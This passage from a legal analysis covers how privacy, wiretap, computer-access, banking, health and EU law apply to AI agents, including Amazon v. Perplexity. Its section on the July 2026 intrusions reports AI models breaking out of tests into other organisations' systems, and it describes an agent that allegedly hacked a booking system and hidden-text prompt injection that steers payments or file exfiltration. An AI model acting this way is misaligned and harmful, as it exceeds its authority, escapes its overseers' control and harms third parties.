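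California also has rules for businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. These businesses must explain their use of the technology beforehand, give people access to information about how it reached the result, and usually let them opt out. They need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

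A business avoids these rules if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules would cover an agent that assigns shifts without such a review, but not one that only books meetings. Because the rules regulate decisions, they do little to limit what an agent may read when making them.

### Wiretap and stored-communications law

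American law protects messages separately from other personal data. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of a communication in transit, and the Stored Communications Act prohibits unauthorised access to messages stored by a communications service. Both laws predate today's AI, but they cover software as well as people. In a 2013 case about Gmail, a federal judge in California let claims proceed over Google's automated scanning of emails for advertising.

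An agent that transcribes a live call raises questions under the Wiretap Act, while one that opens a delivered email mainly raises them under the Stored Communications Act. Consent usually makes the access lawful under both. Under the Wiretap Act, one party to a conversation can normally consent for everyone, unless the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Under the Stored Communications Act, a user can authorise access to messages sent to them. An employee's agent can therefore normally read the employee's own mail without violating either statute, even if the senders would object. Anti-hacking law governs entry into other systems.

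In about a dozen states, recording or intercepting at least some private conversations requires everyone's consent. California's Invasion of Privacy Act lets people claim $5,000 per violation, so a class action over an AI notetaker or call assistant can become very expensive. The outcome often depends on whether the AI supplier counts as an outsider to the conversation. Some judges treat the supplier as the customer's tool, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the recordings for its own ends. Others treat it as an outsider if it is able to use them that way, whether or not it does. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge took the second approach and let callers sue over Google's customer-service AI because Google allegedly could use the calls to improve its own models. Under that approach, a contract that prevents the supplier from reusing the data may also protect its customers from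 lawsuits.

### Will privacy law govern agents more than AI law?

Privacy law already limits what AI agents may read in Europe, while the AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. It also applies to the company that sets an agent's permissions, and it covers general assistants that will never be high-risk under the Act. Breaches of its basic principles can bring fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and people can claim compensation in court. The ICO found that the choice of data and tools affects how the law applies, so engineers can reduce their company's legal duties by limiting what the agent can access.

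Data protection law is less effective at limiting what agents do. An agent may waste a company's money or publish its source code while handling hardly any personal data, and the law includes no tests for hacking ability or for whether a model can escape its developer's control. Companies also judge for themselves whether their use of personal data is necessary and how risky it is. A regulator usually looks at those assessments only after a complaint or an incident, and Tom can complain only if he finds out about the note.

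The claim is much harder to defend in the United States, where an agent's lawful access to personal data depends on the state, the type of record and the size of the company. Under federal law, a mailbox owner's consent can be enough for an agent to read the messages other people sent them.

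## Computer-access law and entry into other people's systems

A mailbox owner can usually let an agent read the mail, but an agent that shops, books or pays also has to enter websites that belong to someone else. The main American law on such entry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking statute from the 1980s. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and a company can sue someone who breaks into its computers.

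Congress wrote the CFAA with human hackers in mind. In 2026 judges and lawyers had to apply it to a shopping agent that entered Amazon with the customer's permission but against Amazon's wishes, and to AI models that entered other companies' systems without being asked to.

### The elements of a violation

The CFAA contains several offences. The one most relevant to agents is section 1030(a)(2). As the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) sets out, a company that sues under it must show that the defendant:

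- intentionally accessed a computer
- did so without authorisation, or exceeded the authorisation it had
- obtained information as a result
- did this to a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any machine connected to the internet
- caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year

Intent, access and authorisation are hard to apply to AI agents. For example, if a company's invoice agent logs in to a supplier's customer portal to download a bill, the person who "accessed" the portal could be the employee who set the task or the company that sells the agent. The supplier may have given permission to the employee but not to software. If the agent ends up in another customer's records, perhaps nobody intended that.

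### Van Buren, hiQ and Power Ventures

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the CFAA. A person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not by using a permitted area for an improper purpose. The Court left open whether a written policy can put an area off limits or only a technical barrier can. Under this rule, the invoice agent could misuse the supplier's price list without breaking the CFAA, but opening another customer's folder might break it.

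In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a company had used software to copy public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that copying data from pages open to everyone is not access "without authorization", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. An agent can therefore read public web pages with little risk under the CFAA in those states.

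The law is different for systems behind a login. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page, and it sent messages inside Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook told Power in writing to stop, but Power continued. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power violated computer-access law by continuing after the letter, though breaking a site's terms of use is not enough on its own. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes this as a principle that lets platforms revoke a third party's access regardless of what their users have agreed to. The principle seemed to threaten companies that sell shopping agents.

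### How Comet entered Amazon

The AI company Perplexity released its web browser Comet in 2025. Comet includes an optional agent called the Assistant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group that filed a brief in support of Perplexity, explains that the product consists of an ordinary browser, the Assistant inside it, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. A purchase goes roughly like this:

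1. The user asks the Assistant to buy, say, a pack of batteries on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers along with the request.
3. The AI systems on those servers work out the next step, such as opening a product page, and send instructions back.
4. The browser on the user's computer requests that page from Amazon, as it would if the user had clicked on it.

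The user's password stays on the user's device, and so does the cookie, a string of characters that Amazon uses to recognise a logged-in customer. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, Amazon's terms of service allow agents only into the public parts of the site and require them to identify themselves. An agent can do this with a user-agent string, a short text that identifies the visiting software to a website. Perplexity chose not to send one that identified the Assistant, and Amazon said it could not tell the Assistant from a human customer. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon blocked the Assistant.

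### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's similar Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The order barred Perplexity from using its agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to delete the customer data it had collected there. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

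Before the appeal ruling, the International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* argued that Amazon would probably win and probably should, but questioned whether the CFAA was the right law for the dispute.

On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the injunction. They found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed its customers' permission. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the judges considered the Assistant a tool. Accessing a computer means entering it, and only the user's browser had entered Amazon's servers, so the user had accessed them. The judges rejected the California claim for the same reason.

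The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's systems, its customers might be accomplices, and the judges doubted that Congress wanted to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Part of that evidence was that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method.

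Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling assessed Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far, and the lawsuit went back to the district court to continue.

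### Was it Perplexity's access or the user's?

Amazon argues that the Assistant does far more than an ordinary browser. Apple's Safari may fill in an address, but it doesn't pick a product and check out. Perplexity's servers direct those steps, so in Amazon's view Perplexity should be responsible for them, just as Power Ventures was held responsible for messages that its users had approved. Amazon had also made its refusal clear, which many website owners don't do.

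Perplexity replied that software has no intent of its own and only carries out what the user wants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that supplying a tool for visiting a website is not the same as visiting it, and that Amazon's reading of the law would let large companies decide which software people may use online. Price-comparison services, journalists and researchers depend on tools that some website owners would prefer to block. Amazon has a commercial interest in the outcome because it launched its own AI agents in 2025.

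The ruling is persuasive on the CFAA, because a customer who logs in to her own account with her own password has not really broken into anything, even if software does the clicking. It is less persuasive on California's CDAFA, which also applies to anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed. Perplexity's servers choose each step, which looks a lot like causing access, and the judges dealt with this point in a single paragraph. California's courts are free to read the state's law differently.

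The judges stressed that they were not setting general legal rules for AI agents. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, whether Amazon's losses counted under the CFAA, and whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing a website. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity might still face legal trouble.

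### Agents that run on the developer's servers

Some agents run a browser on the developer's servers and show the user only the result. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* concludes that agents that don't route their requests through the user's computer carry greater legal risk.

| | Agent in the user's browser, like Comet | Agent on the developer's servers |
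|---|---|---|
| Computer that contacts the website | The user's | The developer's |
| Who "accesses" the website under the CFAA | The user, on the facts of the Amazon case | Undecided, but quite possibly the developer |
| Effect of a written refusal sent to the developer | Little under the CFAA | Possibly decisive, as in *Power Ventures* |
| Closest case | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | *Power Ventures* |

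The developer of a server-based agent would still have a defence. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy's article, cites a copyright case about the cable company Cablevision, which stored customers' television recordings on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. By the same logic, someone who tells a remote agent to buy batteries is the one visiting the shop. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what each developer does to help its users, which would lead to inconsistent results and high legal costs.

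It is odd for so much to depend on where the browser runs, when the customer, password and purchase may be the same either way. The distinction also gives developers a reason to run agents on their users' computers. That isn't necessarily safer, because a remote browser can start without access to any of the user's accounts.

The question doesn't come up for agents that use a website's own application programming interface, because the site has already given permission.

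### What website owners can still do

The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. These bind the people who agreed to them, usually the customers. Amazon could close the account of someone who shops with Comet, or sue them, but few retailers want to do that to customers. Suing the agent's developer for breach of contract is harder unless the developer also accepted the terms, for example by opening an account to test its product.

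A contract claim can succeed where a CFAA claim fails. Ropes & Gray notes that after hiQ won on hacking law, a district court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Website owners may also be able to sue for unfair competition or trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property). In California, the trespass claim requires some harm to the computer or its operation, which one customer's shopping agent is unlikely to cause.

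Technical barriers can keep AI agents out of a website without a lawsuit. Ropes & Gray recommend logins, limits on the number of requests, and software that detects automated visitors. However, an agent in a customer's browser is hard to detect if it does not identify itself. A shop can avoid this problem by requiring a code from the customer's phone before each payment, so that the agent can fill the basket but a person has to approve the purchase.

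Goldman sees no easy answer to how far the law should support website owners. If every site could ban agents in its terms and sue those who ignored the ban, people would face legal risk in everyday activities. But owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors, and Amazon had stated its wishes clearly. He also expects owners to claim more power than they need, whatever the law gives them.

### The July 2026 intrusions

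On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had entered Hugging Face's systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own incident report on 4 August. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that all three disclosures concerned evaluations, not ordinary commercial use. Meta and Google later reported similar incidents, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

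The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that a person who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him, but also quotes several lawyers who doubt that the CFAA applies.

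The Amazon ruling gives OpenAI and Anthropic little help on access, because no customer was involved and the companies were running their own models. They are therefore the obvious candidates for having used the "tool". The obstacle to a charge is intent, since nobody at either company had told the models to enter those systems. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies had intended it, and that an agent's own intent would be hard to attribute to them. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be prepared to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not pursue a CFAA charge under the present statute.

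Some lawyers disagree. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers a person who accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that a company may be reckless if it tests a highly capable model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. They also cite the 1991 case of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread across the early internet and caused far more disruption than he intended. An appeals court upheld his conviction.

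Neither argument removes the need to show intentional access, because section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers reckless damage only when the access itself was intentional. Morris did not mean to cause so much damage, but he wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI apparently wanted its models to stay inside the test. The legal news site Above the Law considers OpenAI's attempt to contain the models a reason to doubt criminal recklessness, though it adds that "It's OK if a robot does it" is not a satisfying answer.

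The defence may weaken with each new incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it had not known what its agents might do. His argument would be stronger if the CFAA punished negligence, because knowing that a model might break out of a test is different from intending it to enter a particular company's computers. But a developer that kept running the same test after learning of an intrusion in progress would find it much harder to deny intent.

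The government has shown little eagerness to test these theories. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. As of 24 September, the FBI had announced no investigation into the companies. The June executive order making AI-assisted hacking a priority for prosecutors does not change the elements they have to prove.

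If a person tells an agent to break into a computer, the CFAA applies to that person much as it would if they had used any other hacking tool. If the agent breaks in on its own during a lawful task, there may be no offender. This gap also affects ordinary users. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Under American law the user might count as the person who accessed the system, as Amazon's customers did, even though he had only asked for a place in the class.

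This discourages close supervision, because a developer or user who watches an agent closely is more likely to know about an intrusion and so to be guilty if it continues. American courts partly limit this incentive by treating people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, but carelessness alone doesn't meet that standard.

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

Civil claims may avoid part of the problem. On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's CDAFA, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes access to it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January, which bars a company that developed or used an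 AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Section 1714.46 removes a defence, but the CDAFA still requires a defendant to have acted "knowingly", so LASST has to show that OpenAI knew enough. LASST may also face a dispute over its right to sue, because the CDAFA gives that right to owners and lessees of the affected computers or data. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable but said at the end of July that his company would not take legal action for the time being (Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026)).

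California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not its hacking law. In the complaint, the state argues that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This approach fits the events better than the CFAA does, because the state can focus on how OpenAI ran its tests and need not identify a person who chose the intrusion. The allegations are still unproven, and compensation for the damage is a separate matter of liability law.

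### British and EU law

Offences under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems also depend on what a person intended or knew. Both laws differ from the CFAA in what counts as access and how much a website's terms matter.

| | CFAA, section 1030(a)(2) | Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | EU directive, Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Accessing a protected computer and obtaining information | Causing a computer to perform any function in order to get access to a program or data | Accessing an information system by infringing a security measure |
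| State of mind | Intentional access | Intent to get access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Intent |
| Does a breach of terms of service suffice? | Not by itself, in the Ninth Circuit | Depends on whether the terms make the access unauthorised | It should not be the sole basis for prosecution |
| Can the victim sue under this law? | Yes, with $5,000 in losses | No | Left to national law |

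Perplexity's successful argument would be weaker in Britain. A company that sends instructions to a customer's laptop causes that laptop to perform a function, so a prosecutor would not need to show that the company's own servers had contacted the shop. The case would depend on authorisation, which under the Act requires consent from someone entitled to control that kind of access to the data. The Act's wording doesn't settle whether a customer qualifies. Amazon would say that only Amazon does, and its written refusals would help to prove that Perplexity knew it lacked authorisation. Perplexity would say that customers can let others into their own accounts.

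In the EU, Comet's developer would be in a stronger position. The directive's requirement to punish access applies only where someone has infringed a security measure, and a customer's agent that logs in with a valid password hasn't obviously done so. Getting round a technical block on agents might count as infringing one. The preamble says that breaching terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. National laws can go further, because the directive sets only minimum rules.

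The July intrusions would be difficult to prosecute under either law. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act covers people who recklessly impair a computer, but only if they know their act is unauthorised, which resembles the CFAA's limit on recklessness. The EU directive makes companies liable if poor supervision by their management allowed "a person under its authority" to commit an offence for the company's benefit. An AI model is not a person, so a developer would apparently not be liable for failing to supervise a model that hacked another company, though it could be liable if an employee did the same.

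## Sector rules in finance, health care and essential services

Banks need a licence, and their regulators can inspect how they supervise staff, suppliers and software without waiting for something to go wrong. Brokers, hospitals and electricity companies have comparable duties. The rules in these sectors bind the firm that uses an AI agent, usually without requiring proof that a person intended what the agent did.

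### Model risk at American banks

US regulators expect banks to manage model risk, the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as credit scores. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice as testing a model before first using it, having independent experts challenge it, and comparing its estimates with what later happens.

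A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance therefore covers a lender's formula for predicting defaults, but not an agent that reads the loan file, runs the formula and drafts the rejection letter. The bank must use its general risk management to decide what controls the agent needs.

The exclusion matters less than it might seem, because the guidance is not binding and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers are left to work out how to handle agentic AI themselves. The complaint is fair, but extending the guidance to agents would not be enough. A bank can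 check a model that predicts defaults against actual defaults, but an agent may take a different series of actions each time. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of agentic AI.

### Supervision, records and customer data

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, requires each firm under Rule 3110 to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says that FINRA rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. It warns that AI agents may exceed their user's authority and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. Firms are to consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to restrict what the agent does.

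The next edition of FINRA's oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. It suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). A quarter of firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

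These are suggestions, and a firm can lawfully let an agent trade. But if the agent bought the wrong shares for 200 customers, the firm would have to explain why its supervision was reasonable without the suggested measures.

Brokers must also keep their business communications, in most cases for at least three years. If an AI agent emails a customer, the firm has to keep the email as if an employee had written it. It is less clear whether the firm must keep the prompts and tool calls that led to the email. FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and recording which version of the model was used.

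Separate rules protect customer data. ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* notes that Regulation S-P requires brokers to have written policies for safeguarding it. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule covers many financial firms that are not banks, including mortgage brokers and tax preparers. These firms must limit each authorised user to the customer information they need for their duties, and log what users do. A tax preparer would have trouble justifying giving an AI agent every client's file to complete one return. If an incident exposes unencrypted information about 500 or more people, the firm must tell the commission within 30 days of discovering it.

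### When a customer's agent pays wrongly

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, sets how much of an unauthorised payment from a consumer's bank account the consumer must bear. It covers debit cards, bank transfers and payments between individuals. The limits, set out in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), depend on whether someone lost an "access device" (a card, code or other means of reaching the account) and on how quickly the customer told the bank.

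Suppose Ana gives an agent access to her bank account and asks it to buy a laptop for under $500. Several things could go wrong:

| What happens | Ana's likely loss to the bank | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys her a laptop for $1,900 | $1,900, unless the shop takes it back | She gave the agent access and received the laptop |
| Ana tells the bank on Tuesday that the agent may no longer pay; on Wednesday it sends $300 to a stranger | $0 | She had withdrawn the agent's authority |
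| Ana learns on Monday that a thief has stolen her login from the agent's supplier. The thief takes $400 on Tuesday, and she tells the bank on Wednesday | $50 | She reported the theft within two business days |
| The same theft, but the thief takes another $1,500 on Thursday and Ana tells the bank on Friday | $500 | $50 of the first payment plus $1,500 makes $1,550, but the cap is $500 |
| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent send $1,900 to a fraudster | $0 or $1,900 | It is unsettled whether this payment is authorised |

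The $500 figure applies only if the bank can show that a report by Wednesday would have prevented Thursday's payment. If Ana ignored her statements for more than 60 days, she could lose everything the thief took after the 60th day.

These limits apply only to unauthorised payments, which are payments that someone other than the consumer initiated without authority and that gave the consumer no benefit. Payments made by someone to whom the consumer gave the access device are generally excluded. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016), gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. The consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

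Lawyers disagree about whether this applies to software. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats the question as largely settled. On its reading, a customer who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows, whether the recipient is a human or an AI. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, leaves open whether letting an agent into an account counts as providing an access device.

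The exception covers a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, but this may not help Ana much. If the agent's supplier stores her login, she has given it to an organisation. If the agent runs on her own computer and is merely her tool, as the Ninth Circuit said of Comet, then she arguably made the payment herself. Her best argument is the fraudster's hidden text, because a payment by someone who obtained an access device through fraud is unauthorised. But the fraudster here never had her login and only misled the agent that had it, so the wording seems to favour the bank.

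Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks could bear the cost of agents' mistakes. Banks must correct an "incorrect" transfer and prove that a disputed payment was authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer asked for, which could make authorisation hard to prove. Still, a bank that pays exactly the amount requested has not obviously made an incorrect transfer, and to prove authorisation it may only need to show that Ana handed over her login.

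Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts. Wells Fargo told customers in November that they were responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Neither a contract nor a customer's carelessness can raise the customer's liability for unauthorised payments above the legal limits, so terms like Wells Fargo's can only affect payments that count as authorised. California is examining whether banks are unfairly shifting losses caused by agents onto customers (PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026)).

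The uncertainty remains when the payment is by credit card. Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap does not apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Card networks usually charge customers nothing for unauthorised payments, but this also depends on what counts as unauthorised. Chargeflow (2026), which sells payment-dispute software, says Visa's rules of 24 October added duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules. The Consumer Bankers Association fears that agents will choose cheaper payment methods that lack these protections, such as stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency).

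Regulation E does not cover business accounts. If a company's invoice agent uses valid credentials to pay a forged bill, the company generally bears the loss under state commercial law, as long as the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that it and the company had agreed on. The company might still have a claim against the agent's supplier under contract or tort law.

### DORA and named senior managers

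The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. It requires them to limit access to data and systems to what approved activities need, and its detailed rules name the principle of least privilege. Nannini and colleagues had to infer this principle from Article 15 of the AI Act. Under DORA, it applies whether or not the AI Act classes a system as high-risk.

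DORA also requires a firm to notify its regulator of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If an AI agent at a bank deleted payment records on a Friday evening, the bank could not wait until Monday to report it.

When a technology supplier's service supports an important function, the contract must include rights of access and audit. The financial firm stays fully responsible. EU regulators can directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

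The UK also holds individuals accountable. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a financial firm must give named executives responsibility for particular parts of the business, including technology at larger firms. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can fine the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined TSB bank's former chief information officer £81,620 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

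A common problem with AI agents is that everyone involved can blame someone else. Making a manager answerable for an agent addresses this by giving that manager a personal reason to ask what it can access. But the requirement to take "reasonable steps" is vague for software that may behave differently tomorrow. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance managers need about AI.

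### Patient records under HIPAA

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that process data for them. Its privacy rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to use and disclose only the minimum necessary patient information. A hospital must identify which kinds of records different staff need and limit their access accordingly.

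An agent that answers billing questions needs dates, treatment codes and the amounts owed. It rarely needs a psychiatrist's notes, so the hospital should block its access to them. The minimum-necessary rule doesn't apply when a hospital sends records to another provider for treatment, so clinical agents can be given wider access than administrative ones.

HIPAA's security rule fits AI agents well for a text from 2003. It allows access only to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights, so a hospital cannot treat an agent as an extension of the employee who started it. The hospital must also record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data.

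Under HIPAA, a supplier that handles patient data for the hospital is a business associate. The hospital must sign a contract that limits what the supplier may do with the data and requires it to report breaches. Regulators can also penalise the supplier directly. Any subcontractor that receives the records needs a similar contract, and this would include a model developer whose servers process the agent's prompts. A nurse who pastes a patient's chart into a public chatbot without such a contract has probably caused a HIPAA violation, even if nobody else sees the text.

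### When software becomes a medical device

HIPAA protects the data but doesn't test whether an agent's medical advice is any good. That is partly the job of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must:

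- not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces
- work with medical information about a patient, or general medical knowledge
- give its recommendations to a health professional
- let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software

Under FDA rules, an agent that books follow-up appointments is not a medical device. One that suggests a drug dose to a doctor and shows its reasons may be exempt. If the same agent set the dose on an infusion pump by itself, it would almost certainly be a device, because no professional would review the recommendation first. Permission to act can therefore change an agent's legal status under FDA rules, whereas the AI Act's high-risk test does not depend on how broad an agent's permissions are.

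The FDA loosened its reading of the exemption in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software merely for offering a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Makers of software regulated as a device can get advance approval for a plan of later changes, though this suits scheduled updates better than an agent whose behaviour drifts.

### The same records in a consumer chatbot

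A patient may download her medical records and give them to a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot is then working for her rather than the hospital, so it is normally neither a HIPAA provider nor a business associate. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records.

| | Hospital's agent | Patient's own chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Applies to the hospital and its supplier | Usually does not apply |
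| Limit on access | Minimum necessary for most uses | Whatever the patient agrees to share |
| Contract | HIPAA sets its main terms | The company's terms of service |
| After a breach | Notice to patients and the health department within 60 days | Often notice to users and the Federal Trade Commission within 60 days |

The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule covers many apps that hold personal health records. Sharing a user's data without permission counts as a breach, so the rule gives some protection against a chatbot company that passes diagnoses to advertisers. General privacy laws in some states may add more protection.

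The FDA's exemption for clinical software doesn't cover advice to patients. A general chatbot still usually avoids being classed as a medical device because its maker doesn't sell it for diagnosis and says so in the terms, even though patients ask it for diagnoses.

### Essential services in Europe

The EU's NIS2 Directive covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and drinking water. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover and assets. It takes effect through national laws, several of which came late. Organisations must have policies on access control, manage the security of their suppliers, and use multi-factor authentication where appropriate. Their management must approve and oversee these measures, and can be personally liable.

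A 2024 EU regulation sets detailed access rules for cloud companies, data centres and some other digital providers. They must grant access according to need and least privilege, and their policies must cover access by other systems as well as by people. A water company is bound only by the general wording and its national rules, although an agent connected to its pumps could do far more damage.

After a significant incident, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The duty to report applies whatever the cause, so an AI agent that shuts down a substation by mistake can trigger it just as a hacker can.

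### Connected products and the Cyber Resilience Act

Unlike NIS2, which regulates organisations that run services, the Cyber Resilience Act regulates the makers of products. Most of the Act's requirements start on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. If attackers used hidden text to make a desktop assistant send out its users' files, the maker would probably have to report the attack, even if the assistant went on sale years earlier.

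From December 2027, products must also come with secure default settings, protect against unauthorised access, and process only the data they need for their intended purpose. This data limit covers all kinds of data, so unlike the GDPR it would protect source code and price lists. As with the AI Act, the maker describes the intended purpose, so a broad description such as "general assistant" could allow a product to process a wide range of data.

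### The American equivalents

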